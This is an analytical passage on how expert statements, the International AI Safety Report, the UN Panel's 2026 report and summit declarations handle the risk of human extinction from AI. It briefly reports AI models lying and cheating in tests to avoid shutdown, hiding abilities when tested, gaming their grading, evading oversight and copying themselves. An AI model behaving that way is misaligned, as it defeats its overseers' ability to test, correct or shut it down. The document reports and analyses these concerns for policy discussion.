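The 2023 statement was entirely about extinction, but later joint statements mostly leave it out. Hinton and Bengio signed both the 2023 statement and the Red Lines call, which doesn't contain the word, so the change can't be because the leading signatories stopped believing in the risk. A more likely reason is that the later statements ask governments for something specific. People who want limits on AI can win more allies by talking about control, which matters to those who worry about jobs, weapons or elections as well as to those who expect everyone to die. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose supporters include teachers, actors and Christian leaders, is likewise presented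 as a declaration for keeping humans in charge.

People who have publicly warned of extinction from AI have also put their names to official reports that leave it out, so the omission alone is weak evidence of what a report's writers believe.

### The warnings of September 2026

Recent statements by individuals have been much blunter than the joint statements. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private (post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026).

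Both claims are about other people's beliefs, which outsiders normally cannot check. But Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly the next day that Coxon was right. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*), and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

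Employees had left AI companies with similar warnings before. But this time, as Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, important people still at the company publicly agreed. It isn't clear how many colleagues Hubinger's "we" includes, since Carlsmith found himself more worried than most people there.

Bilal Chughtai, a research engineer who had left Google DeepMind in July, followed on 14 September with a post warning that AI could kill everyone and that "we might be running out of time to avoid this outcome". The post is quoted in a Reuters report, published by Daily Maverick as *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026). A week later, AFP reported comments by an unnamed engineer who had left DeepMind in July, almost certainly Chughtai. AFP's report, published by New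 Vision as *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026), has the engineer warning that it might already be "too late to avoid" humanity's eradication. That is a much more hopeless claim than the one Reuters quoted directly, and readers who saw only AFP's report would have had no reason to suspect the discrepancy.

Others from DeepMind also gave warnings, though they didn't all predict the same outcome. Neel Nanda, a research scientist there, saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction and called that figure "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Josh Engels, who had recently left DeepMind's safety team, warned of "immense harm" within five years, as Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026) reports. That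 phrase could mean extinction or something less severe, such as a terrible cyberattack.

A figure of 10% isn't unusual among AI researchers. Nearly half of those who answered AI Impacts' first direct question in 2023 put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. Hubinger's claim is more extreme than a 10% answer to that question, because it covers only the next ten years and only outcomes in which everyone dies. The AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a median estimate of 3% for extinction from AI by the end of the century.

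### Christiano, Hinton and the word "takeover"

After Coxon's resignation, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI systems on human feedback, also warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Chivers (2026) reported this in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. The headline describes a warning about extinction, but Christiano's own phrase is about loss of control and would fit easily into an official report.

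In November 2026 Christiano told the audience at the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto, that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's report *'Sock puppets'* (2026). The worry is that training rewards AI systems for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control.

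Neither remark is a forecast that everyone will die, and quoting Christiano's Toronto remark as one goes beyond what he said. In a 2023 post, *My views on "doom"*, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most humans would die because of one at 11%. So he thought most people would survive in about half of the possible takeovers, and even the death of most humans would not be extinction. His estimates have probably changed since then, and he may now be more pessimistic about both outcomes.

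### Those who reject the warnings

Hinton and Bengio signed the 2023 statement, but Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and their co-winner of the 2018 Turing Award, did not. He wrote on social media that superhuman AI was "nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks", largely because it didn't exist yet. He thought it was premature to discuss making such a system safe before anyone had a basic design for AI as capable as a dog. He also told the BBC that fear of an AI takeover was "a projection of human nature on machines".

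The first of these arguments is weaker now that AI systems have solved mathematical problems that had stumped people for decades, though LeCun could answer that a dog understands the physical world in ways a language model still doesn't. His second argument, like Thorstad's, is about motive, so improvements in AI's abilities don't refute it.

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, and questioned whether society should risk "loss of control of our civilization". The Distributed AI Research Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded to study AI's effects on people outside the big companies, objected. Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied that "the harms from so-called AI are real and present", and named the exploitation of workers, the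 spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. They didn't want concern to centre on "imaginary 'powerful digital minds'".

Gebru and colleagues replied two months before the extinction statement, so they weren't responding to it, but their objection applies to it too. They thought the question of extinction distracted from what companies were already doing, which doesn't mean they thought extinction was unlikely. People who consider the question a distraction also have good reason not to answer surveys about it.

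Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told CBS in September 2026 that there was a 0% chance that the world would end in 2030 (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). He accepted that concerns about AI safety were legitimate, but saw safety as a problem for engineers and called the public warnings "irresponsible". Several members of the UN Panel also criticised apocalyptic language that month, but did not claim that the risk was zero.

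Huang's answer contradicts Coxon's "end of the decade", but most of the dispute is about longer periods. Hubinger's ten-year period runs until 2036, and surveys usually ask about a century or set no time limit. A person could agree with Huang about 2030 and still sign every statement in the table. A probability of exactly zero is also hard to defend, because no evidence could raise it. Huang and some of the people he was criticising were probably speaking for emphasis.

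### What a count of signatures leaves out

AI Impacts knew how many researchers it had contacted, so it could report that 15% of them replied. Open letters have no equivalent response rate. 300 signatures would show strong support if the organisers had asked 400 people, but almost none if they had asked 40,000. The 1,171 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* are a large group, but Google alone employs well over 100,000 people. Most of them don't work on frontier AI, and nobody has published how many of those who do saw the statement.

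The extinction statement's list of signatories also doesn't show who refused to sign. Of the three people who shared the 2018 Turing Award, two signed and the third, Yann LeCun, rejected the statement. His view is known because he is famous and outspoken. Other researchers who didn't sign may have thought the claim false, disliked the comparison with nuclear war, feared trouble at work or missed the email.

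The number of signatures on a statement depends heavily on who is allowed to sign. The Center for AI Safety confirmed each signature by email or personal contact. The Statement on Superintelligence was open to the public, and on the first day the Future of Life Institute reported more than 15,000 names, while news reports counted 700 prominent ones. The total had passed 50,000 by the time the Center for AI Safety described the statement in its newsletter. People could also sign through a separate campaign site, and plex (2025), in *Statement on Superintelligence*, suspected that the organisers were adding those less thoroughly checked names to the total. Most of the growth therefore reflects the campaign's reach. The few hundred names at the top are the relevant ones for judging scientists' opinion, but many of the same people sign every letter, so adding the lists together would count Hinton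 and Bengio several times.

Experts who signed the one-sentence 2023 statement may disagree with one another, because it gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign it, since a 1% chance of losing eight billion people is equivalent to 80 million expected deaths. Someone who puts the risk at 90%, or who fears only terrorists with engineered viruses, could sign it too. Even some of the sceptics in the 2023 forecasting debate might have signed, since they found their own low estimates worrying.

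*Pacing the Frontier* shows these differences because some signatories explained why they signed. Shengjia Zhao expects AI to soon surpass the best people on almost every measure of intelligence, bringing unprecedented risks. Laura Weidinger's statement begins "If it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity", the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor use to argue that AI is a normal technology. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at another company, signed mainly to show that coordination might be necessary. All three want the same tools, but a reader who saw only their names would not know how differently they see the future.

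### Interests on both sides

Huang said the people issuing warnings "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", but admitted that he didn't know their motives. He suspects that AI companies want relief from existing laws. Other motives are also possible. A company that calls its product dangerous also advertises how powerful it is, and strict rules can be harder on small competitors than on large firms. Campaign groups raise money from people who are worried. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown in September 2026, which could protect the public but could also preserve their lead.

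Huang has at least as much at stake, because Nvidia sells the chips that most advanced AI runs on. It could not have become the world's most valuable company without that demand, and a serious slowdown would hurt it directly. LeCun worked for a company that was building AI when he dismissed the danger. Gebru and her co-authors had no AI products to sell, although they compete with extinction campaigners for funding and attention.

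Commercial motives explain the resignations less well. Coxon's statement that the warning was "not a marketing stunt" is weak evidence by itself, but he also left the industry. Hubinger stayed, and said publicly that his employer had no plan for controlling the technology it is trying to build. People rarely invent statements that embarrass their own side, so this is good evidence that he believes what he wrote, though it doesn't make his 10% estimate any better founded than those of colleagues who kept quiet.

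## What official reports and declarations say

Every edition of the International AI Safety Report contains the word "extinction", but the UN Panel's *Preliminary Report* and the declarations from international summits do not.

The texts that don't use the word "extinction" also differ a lot. Some don't mention disasters on that scale, while others use a broader term, such as "catastrophic harm", which could include the death of everyone. A search for "extinction" alone would miss this difference, although a government that signs a warning of catastrophe has accepted much more than one that signs a text about access to computing power. It is more useful to sort the texts into three groups: those that don't refer to extinction at all, those that use a broader term instead, and those that present it as something experts disagree about.

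### Three editions of the International AI Safety Report

In the section on loss of control in the interim report from DSIT, Britain's science department, the word "extinction" appears only in a quotation. The report says leading researchers have emphasised scenarios in which society loses control of AI, and gives the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement as an example. It adds that the statement doesn't explicitly refer to loss of control, that the risk is highly contentious, and that scientists' opinions cannot replace research.

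The worst outcome the report describes in its own words is "catastrophic harm to humans". It says some researchers have explored hypothetical scenarios in which advanced systems do such harm, especially if people get in the way of a system's goals. It also says that permanently losing control of some AI systems need not be a catastrophe, because computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

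The same section covers much of the argument that AI could take over. It describes mathematical results on power-seeking like Turner's, then raises much the same objection to them as Thorstad. Readers of the interim edition therefore got both sides of a debate about extinction, but could learn from only one quoted sentence that some of the participants feared extinction.

The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) was more explicit. It included the "marginalisation or extinction of humanity" among the possible outcomes of losing control. Like the AI Impacts surveys, this wording pairs extinction with a form of disempowerment, so readers can't tell how many of the experts who take such outcomes seriously expect people to die.

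Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) kept the phrase in the second full edition and attributed the belief to "some experts". They cited six works for the view that human extinction is plausible and four for the view that such outcomes are not. They chose the examples, so the numbers don't measure opinion in the field, but they do show that the writers treated extinction as a scientific dispute with a literature on each side. The writing group included people from different sides, among them Sayash Kapoor, who considers catastrophic misalignment speculative, and Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

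The reports became more explicit about the worst outcome but vaguer about its likelihood. DSIT's 2024 edition described three groups of experts, who thought loss of control was implausible, likely, or unlikely but serious enough to consider. The 2026 edition combines the last two groups into one, which considers loss of control "sufficiently likely" to merit attention because it could be so severe. That wording would fit both someone who puts the chance at 1% and someone who puts it at 90%.

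### What the Safety Report leaves out

The executive summaries are less explicit about extinction than the chapters. Those of the interim and 2026 editions both discuss loss of control without using the word "extinction". The 2026 summary says that current systems can't yet cause loss of control, but not what might happen to people if later systems did. A minister who read only that summary would not learn that some experts fear extinction, which the report first mentions in connection with loss of control on page 76.

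Even there, Bengio and colleagues don't explain how everyone would die. They identify three conditions for losing control: AI systems must have the necessary abilities, they must tend to use them harmfully, and people must deploy them where they can do damage. They list seven relevant abilities, including deception, persuasion, evading oversight and making copies of themselves. RAND's list of what an AI system would need to cause extinction overlaps with this one, but also includes control over the physical systems that would be used to kill people. The Safety Report's section stops at the point where people can no longer regain control, and treats extinction as one possible result. The interim edition came a little closer to an explanation. It mentioned that people who imagine such scenarios often have in mind AI's scientific abilities, including those relevant to biological weapons.

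The section on loss of control also covers only the active kind. A footnote refers readers to a section on human autonomy for the passive kind, which comes from relying too heavily on AI. According to the executive summary, that section covers weaker critical thinking, too much trust in AI's answers, and companion apps that leave some users lonelier. These problems are real, but far less severe than the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which people lose the means to feed themselves.

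The 2026 section also gives no probability. It reports that expert opinion "varies greatly" but leaves out the estimates from the AI Impacts surveys and the 2022 forecasting tournament. Bengio and colleagues don't object to forecasts, since they worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on predictions of what AI will be able to do by 2030. But they list "uncertainty estimation" among the gaps in research on loss of control, which suggests that they didn't consider the existing estimates good enough. That view is defensible, but omitting these figures means policymakers can't tell whether expert estimates range from 0.1% to 1% or from 1% to 50%.

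The wording on loss of control has changed more between editions than the space given to it. The section takes up about three pages of the interim edition, ten of the 2025 edition and eight of the 2026 edition, which is shorter overall. That is around a twentieth of the main text or less in each edition.

Bengio has been more direct outside the Safety Report. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (February 2025), which he co-wrote, concentrates on loss of control because, according to many AI researchers, its severity "could go as far as human extinction". The paper cites the Center for AI Safety's statement and the AI Impacts survey, and argues that an unlikely event can be as worrying as a likely one if it is bad enough. The first full Safety Report had come out weeks earlier, with a disclaimer that it did not represent its chair's views.

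The paper's title also shows how Bengio uses the word "catastrophic", which covers extinction both in that paper and in the 2026 Safety Report. This is some reason to read it the same way in the UN Panel's report, which he helped write, but the 39 other members who agreed to that text may have had smaller disasters in mind.

### The UN Panel's Preliminary Report

The words "extinction" and "existential" don't appear in the main text of the UN Panel's report, and "catastrophic" appears only twice, first in the executive summary's warning of "catastrophic outcomes". The Panel's first examples are novices using AI for fraud, hacking, disinformation, biotechnology or financial manipulation. It then raises the lack of reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. These examples could include anything from a large fraud to an engineered global pandemic, so they don't make clear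 how bad an outcome the Panel meant.

The second time is at the end of a section on AI agents, where the Panel writes that rules on liability, oversight and incident reporting need to account for who controls an agent, so that society doesn't build systems "with a potential for catastrophic harm".

Loss of control comes up more often. The Panel writes that the risk "grows significantly" as people give AI systems more freedom to act, and that current oversight can't deal with systems that hide their abilities or intentions. This is much stronger than the wording of 2024, when DSIT's writers judged the risk from the systems of the time to be negligible. But the Panel also lists loss of control alongside bias, deception and sycophancy as one of four prominent risks of misalignment. Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter its users and agree with them, has contributed to deaths, according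 to lawsuits the Panel describes. But it can't end human civilisation, and the list doesn't show that the risks differ so much in scale.

Much of the takeover argument is nevertheless in the report. The Panel describes AI models that lied and cheated in tests to avoid being shut down. It warns that models can recognise when they are being tested and could hide dangerous abilities. It also says that AI now contributes to AI research, that some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, and that it makes it harder to keep control of systems that "might eventually outsmart humans". Its list of possible long-term developments includes self-improving agents and an exponential acceleration of the technology, which is essentially Good's intelligence explosion. The consequences it names there are that AI becomes deeply embedded in the economy and converges with quantum computing and biotechnology.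 It does not discuss what would happen to people if they could not control the self-improving agents.

One other passage touches on permanence, which helps set existential risks apart from other catastrophes. In a paragraph about governing under uncertainty, the Panel writes that mistakes with AI "are not always reversible". This doesn't address scale, since smaller harms such as a leak of medical records can also be irreversible.

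### How the UN Panel treats other uncertain futures

The UN Panel's omission of extinction is more noticeable because its economic chapter treats an uncertain future as one might expect a report to treat extinction, by setting out several scenarios. In the conservative estimate, AI adds less than 1% to productivity over ten years. In the intermediate one, the economy ends up 5% to 7% larger. In an extreme scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while real wages fall sharply, and labour's share of income drops from about 60% towards zero once AI does more than about 80% of tasks. The chapter also gives the median forecast of a large group of economists, AI researchers, policy specialists and superforecasters.

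That last forecast comes from a study led by Ezra Karger with the Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the 2022 tournament on existential risk. The Panel therefore knew of the institute's work and was willing to use expert forecasts as evidence, but it didn't use the ones about extinction. One good reason to treat them differently, which the Panel doesn't give, is that forecasts of productivity in 2030 can be checked within a few years, while forecasts of extinction can't usefully be checked. But the Panel also includes a full-automation scenario that no one can check soon.

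None of the report's 386 references is a survey of researchers' views on extinction. The list omits the AI Impacts survey by Grace and colleagues, one of the largest surveys of AI researchers. It includes several people closely associated with the subject, but for other work. Nick Bostrom is listed as a co-author of an article on how swarms of AI agents could threaten democracy. The Panel cites a 2015 paper on designing systems that accept correction, co-written by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, when it writes that methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems remain underdeveloped. The Panel also cites the 2026 Safety Report several times, including on misalignment, so a reader who followed that reference could find the passage on extinction.

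A section on evidence gaps lists seven areas in which the Panel can't yet draw confident conclusions. They are:

- whether productivity gains will spread to the whole economy
- effects on jobs
- the use of AI by non-state groups to make chemical and biological weapons
- environmental costs
- the global supply chain for AI
- how well governance instruments work
- effects on individuals and societies

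Loss of control isn't on the list, which is surprising because the Panel elsewhere describes keeping AI agents controllable as an unsolved problem. The item on weapons comes closest to extinction. The Panel writes that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop dangerous biological agents, and that the conditions under which this could lead to deliberately created pandemics are poorly understood. The item doesn't mention extinction, though such pandemics are one of the main ways it could happen. The Panel explains at the start that the list covers only some of the most pressing risks, so leaving a subject out doesn't mean the members thought it unimportant.

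The plans for thematic briefs likewise mention neither extinction nor loss of control. They list the environment, child safety, governance instruments, and AI in space, quantum technology, the courts and financial markets. This list wasn't complete either, because the Panel issued its brief on the risk of losing human control after the Hugging Face incident. The incident had moved the subject up the agenda within months, which a survey of opinions about the distant future had not done.

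### Advisory reports

For its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN's earlier advisory body instead asked 348 experts from 68 countries how worried they were about various harms from AI. About seven in ten were concerned or very concerned that harms would become substantially more serious or widespread over the next 18 months. Of the experts polled, 78% were worried about damage to the reliability of information, and 75% about states' use of AI in armed conflict.

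This poll and the AI Impacts surveys both questioned AI experts, but they are hardly comparable because the poll asked only about the next 18 months. Someone who expected nothing terrible in that time but saw a 20% chance of extinction by 2060 could have told the UN only about the first belief. A short period is sensible for a body that wants governments to act soon, because they can do something about next year's disinformation. But it also makes the largest and most distant dangers look small, whatever the experts think of them.

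In the same year, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development published the conclusions of an expert group on AI's long-term future. The group chose ten priority risks, which range from more sophisticated cyberattacks to the concentration of power in a few companies or countries. The list doesn't include extinction, but it does include two of its suspected causes, competitive races in which developers neglect safety and inadequate methods for aligning AI systems with human values. A government could work on both problems without taking a position on whether they might lead to extinction.

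### Summit declarations and UN resolutions

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident. The Bletchley Declaration also mentions unintended "issues of control", but it doesn't use the words "extinction" or "existential". Its wording is still unusually strong for a document that rival governments negotiated, and no later summit declaration has matched it.

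Six months later in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union wrote about "severe risks" instead. China took part in the summit but didn't join their statement. The statement was more specific than the Bletchley Declaration in one respect, describing how AI systems might evade human oversight by getting around safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting themselves without permission. It is the clearest example of a text that describes how an AI takeover could begin but not how it could end.

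The Paris summit of February 2025 produced a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Its signatories praised the safety work of the two earlier summits and promised to keep addressing AI's risks to the integrity of information. They didn't mention catastrophic harm or loss of control. Britain and the United States refused to sign, but not because the statement left out extinction. A year later, the declaration from the New Delhi summit was mainly about sharing AI's benefits widely. Its themes included access to computing, economic growth and trustworthy systems.

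The General Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI, which it adopted without a vote in March 2024, calls for "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems that support sustainable development. A second, in July 2024, is about helping poorer countries build their own expertise. The resolution that set up the UN Panel in 2025 is mostly about how the Panel and the Global Dialogue will work. None of the three mentions extinction, and all three leave out military uses of AI.

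| Text | Where "extinction" appears | Wording closest to it | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report, interim edition, 2024 | In a quotation, in the section on loss of control | "catastrophic harm to humans" | Expert disagreement |
| Safety Report, 2025 | In the section on loss of control | "marginalisation or extinction of humanity" | Expert disagreement |
| Safety Report, 2026 | In the section on loss of control, but not the summary | "marginalisation or extinction of humanity" | Expert disagreement |
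| UN Panel, *Preliminary Report*, 2026 | Nowhere in the main text | "catastrophic outcomes" | Broader term |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Nowhere | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Broader term |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Nowhere | "severe risks" | Broader term |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Nowhere | Risks to the integrity of information | Absent |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Nowhere | Trustworthy AI | Absent |
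| General Assembly resolutions, 2024 and 2025 | Nowhere | "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI | Absent |

The summit declarations have become less explicit about the worst risks from AI, while the Safety Report has become more explicit. Governments first described the risks as "catastrophic", then as "severe", and then wrote about disinformation and access instead. The scientists they had commissioned at first only quoted other people on extinction but later named it themselves. The delegates in Paris and New Delhi therefore had a more explicit account of the worst case than the delegates at Bletchley. The evidence of danger had not weakened, but the hosts had changed the summits' theme from safety at Bletchley to action in Paris and impact in New Delhi.

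### Officials speaking for themselves

Politicians and UN officials have often been blunter in speeches than in the texts their governments or organisations approve. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in a speech a week before hosting the Bletchley summit, though he added that people did not need to lose sleep over it. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had quoted the same sentence to the European Parliament that September. Britain and the European Union then both signed the summit's declaration, which does not use the word "extinction", even though their leaders knew about the warning.

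António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told reporters in June 2023 that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat to humanity, comparable to nuclear war, and that the world had to take them seriously. When the UN Panel released its report three years later, the comment from Guterres on its website was "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand." He was passing on a warning in the first remark and praising a scientific body in the second, so the two don't contradict each other, but only the first mentions what some of the scientists fear.

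In September 2026, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, warned of an "existential" risk from AI, in the same weeks as the warnings from current and former employees of AI companies. That word doesn't appear in the report the UN's scientific panel had published two months earlier. Türk speaks for his office and can choose his own words, whereas 40 panel members had to find wording that most of them could accept.

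Officials don't always use "existential" in the technical sense in their speeches. On the first day of the Bletchley summit, Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, asked in London whether it was not existential for an elderly man to lose his health cover because of a faulty AI algorithm. She wanted to widen the debate to harms that people were already suffering. Used this way, the word covers almost anything that ruins a life, and listeners can't tell from it whether a speaker is worried about humanity's survival.

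In a speech on 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, called on all nations to agree that humans must always remain in control of AI. He warned that AI could soon begin to improve itself without human direction. His office announced the speech under the title *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham wants to turn the principle of human control into an international agreement during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Governments could sign such an agreement whatever they believe about extinction.

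Speeches like these are weak evidence about the risk itself, since none of the speakers is an AI researcher and most were repeating what scientists had told them. They are better evidence about why the declarations omit extinction. If leaders will quote a warning of extinction in public but not put it in a joint text, then the word is not taboo in government and is more likely to be left out when many parties have to agree on the wording.

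### How far the claim of omission holds

The claim that official international documents often leave out human extinction is strongest for negotiated declarations. No summit declaration or General Assembly resolution on AI mentions extinction, and the most recent ones don't contain a broader term that could include it either.

The International AI Safety Report mentions human extinction, so it is wrong to say that the document as a whole leaves it out. The report cites people who find extinction plausible and people who don't, and leaves the question open. A fairer criticism is that it mentions extinction briefly and late, and omits it from the summary, which is the part busy officials are most likely to read.

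The UN Panel's report is the hardest to classify. It never mentions extinction, but it includes many of the reasons for fearing it, such as AI systems that deceive their testers and the prospect of machines that improve themselves. When a specialist reads "catastrophic outcomes" after such a list, they will think of extinction, but a diplomat who has never met the argument will probably think of a cyberattack or a financial crisis, and nothing in the text would correct that impression.

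None of these texts rules out extinction, so omitting it doesn't support the sceptics. The omission also isn't evidence that officials secretly fear extinction. Adding the word "extinction" to every report would change less than it might seem. The Safety Report includes it but does not indicate whether the experts who take extinction seriously put the chance at one in a thousand or one in two.

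## How mandates and drafting rules shape the reports

Nothing in the UN Panel's mandate forbids it to discuss human extinction. In resolution 79/325, adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly asked the Panel to review existing research on AI's "opportunities, risks and impacts", and set no limit on how severe or distant a risk may be. However, the Panel's annual report can't deal with military AI, and it must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can't recommend policies.

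### What the military exclusion removes

Negotiators tightened the military limit over the summer of 2025. The opening paragraph of the second revised draft of the UN General Assembly resolution mentioned the non-military domain only to describe the Global Digital Compact. In the third draft, negotiators added that the resolution itself "does not touch" military uses of AI. By the fourth, in July, they had extended the limit to the Panel's activities, as in the final text. The drafts show that governments decided to keep military AI out of the Panel's work, but there is no comparable record of a decision to leave out extinction.

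The UN Panel lists what it left out for this reason: military applications, lethal autonomous weapons, and the misuse of chemical and biological technology where that concerns the military. This affects the four main routes to extinction very differently:

- War or accident: most of this route is out of bounds. AI that speeds up a war until it turns nuclear, or that mistakes a harmless signal for a missile attack, is a military use.
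- Misuse: the Panel can consider terrorists who design a virus with AI, but not a government's biological weapons programme, which would have far more money and better laboratories.
- Takeover: companies build the most advanced systems mainly for civilian use, so the Panel can ask whether people will keep control of them. It can't easily examine what would happen if such a system got hold of weapons, which is one of the more obvious ways it could defeat people.
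- Gradual displacement: nearly all of this remains, except the replacement of soldiers, which Kulveit and colleagues consider one reason why states might stop needing their people.

The limit depends more on who uses a technology than on what it can do. Bengio told the General Assembly in June that the Panel covered cyberattacks because criminals and terrorists can launch them too, according to an automatic transcript (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026).

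The exclusion explains why the Panel has no chapter on AI and nuclear war, but not why its discussion of loss of control stops short of extinction, since the Panel clearly considered loss of control part of its job.

### Choosing the 40 members

The Secretary-General, António Guterres, held an open call and recommended 40 people. The UN General Assembly had told him to look for outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, and to balance regions, genders and disciplines. Governments could nominate candidates. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff were ineligible.

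In February 2026 the Assembly appointed everyone on the list by 117 votes to 2. According to the United Nations, Paraguay and the United States voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states didn't vote. AP (2026) reported strong American objections, but the United States still has two members on the list. The members come from 37 countries, and only China and Germany also have two.

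This way of choosing members probably affects what the report covers. The Assembly asked for a balance of regions and disciplines, but not of opinions about extreme risks. A panel that includes child safety specialists, a philosopher and a journalist will tend to write about more subjects than a panel of loss-of-control researchers, and have less space for each.

There is no sign that governments edited the text. Members have promised not to take instructions from any government, and the three staff who helped with drafting answered to the Panel on content. But Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* criticizes the Panel for naming its donors without giving amounts or conditions, and for not publishing its members' declarations of interest. The article adds that this is not evidence of capture. Without this information, though, outsiders have to take some of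 the Panel's independence on trust.

### Six weeks of writing

At the launch, Ressa said the members wrote the report "in about a month and a half", according to UN Transcripts. They met in person for three days in Madrid in April and held more than 60 meetings online. Bengio had warned the General Assembly that a first report on this schedule could not be comprehensive.

The members divided into seven working groups:

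- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual flourishing and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

Members ranked the groups they wanted to join, and a smaller editorial group with volunteers from each one handled urgent decisions.

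Extinction doesn't fit neatly into any one of the Panel's seven groups. The first group could ask whether AI systems will escape control, the security group could ask what those systems could then do, and the economics group could ask whether people would still have an income. An argument that everyone might die depends on several of these questions at once, so each group could reasonably have left it to another. The Panel tried to prevent such gaps by letting all members read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings.

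The members also selected for relevance. Bengio told the Assembly that the Panel wanted to highlight the parts of the scientific literature that matter for policy decisions. Someone applying that test could leave out extinction, because nobody can say how likely it is and governments may not know what to do about it, or could consider it the most policy-relevant subject of all. Bengio didn't say whether or how the Panel had applied the test to extinction.

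Bengio thought the report gave too little space to a related subject, AI that improves itself. When Russia asked about it, he replied that the report raised the question "very briefly" and that it "deserves more". At the launch he explained the danger to reporters at length. He said AI already writes most of the code for the next generation of AI, and some people in the companies think systems able to design their own successors could be 18 months to two years away. He called this one plausible scenario among several and said the world was not ready for it.

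### "The floor of our concern"

Ressa gave the fullest account of how the need for agreement affected the wording. At the launch on 1 July, she called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She explained that when 40 scientists from 40 different contexts have to agree, "you don't drift toward the most alarming claim" but "build toward the center". She said the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation, and the result was "the minimum we all agree on". She had told the General Assembly much the same on 19 June, describing this as the drawback of consensus.

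This remark is the closest thing to an official explanation of the report's restraint, but it applies to the whole report, and Ressa didn't say that extinction was among the contested findings. She didn't blame international politics either, saying that the differences between nations were not the hardest part. In June she described a debate that ran "from risks to opportunities", in which members from developing countries spoke strongly for the opportunities.

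"The minimum we all agree on" also describes a stricter rule than the one the UN Panel used. In its disclaimer, the Panel claims only "broad consensus" and doesn't expect any member to endorse every point. Bengio told the Assembly that nobody could veto what the majority thought. At the end, each member could review the whole text and record a disagreement at the back of the report, but none recorded one.

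Members who fear extinction, including Bengio, could have put on record that the report didn't mention it, but they didn't. They may have found the omission reasonable in a short first report, or thought that showing agreement mattered more than adding one more warning. Members who found the phrase "catastrophic outcomes" too alarming also accepted it.

Tech Policy Press criticizes the Panel for publishing a "smoothed broad consensus" when the Panel describes its own mandate as documenting scientific "consensus and disagreements". This criticism is more serious than the one about donors. Ressa told the Assembly that dissent "stays visible" during drafting. Members may have been able to see it, but the report doesn't show readers who disagreed or about what.

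The co-chairs used stronger language in their own statements, which didn't need the agreement of 38 colleagues. In the press release quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio said science could not rule out that more capable AI would cause "catastrophic harm", either on its own or through misuse. In a joint message quoted in Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, the co-chairs said the race for advantage was leading the world "into risks whose magnitude is grossly underestimated". This difference in tone is what one would expect if consensus softened the report, but neither statement uses the word "extinction".

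### Why the Panel keeps science apart from policy

Bengio argued that the Panel should avoid recommendations because scientists can establish what AI systems do, but what people want from AI is a matter of values. At the launch, he warned that when the two mix, "the truth gets distorted". He said that people who had seen the political wrangling over climate summaries had advised the Panel to keep them apart. Governments can argue about policy in the Global Dialogue instead. Ressa added that a report without prescriptions is usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

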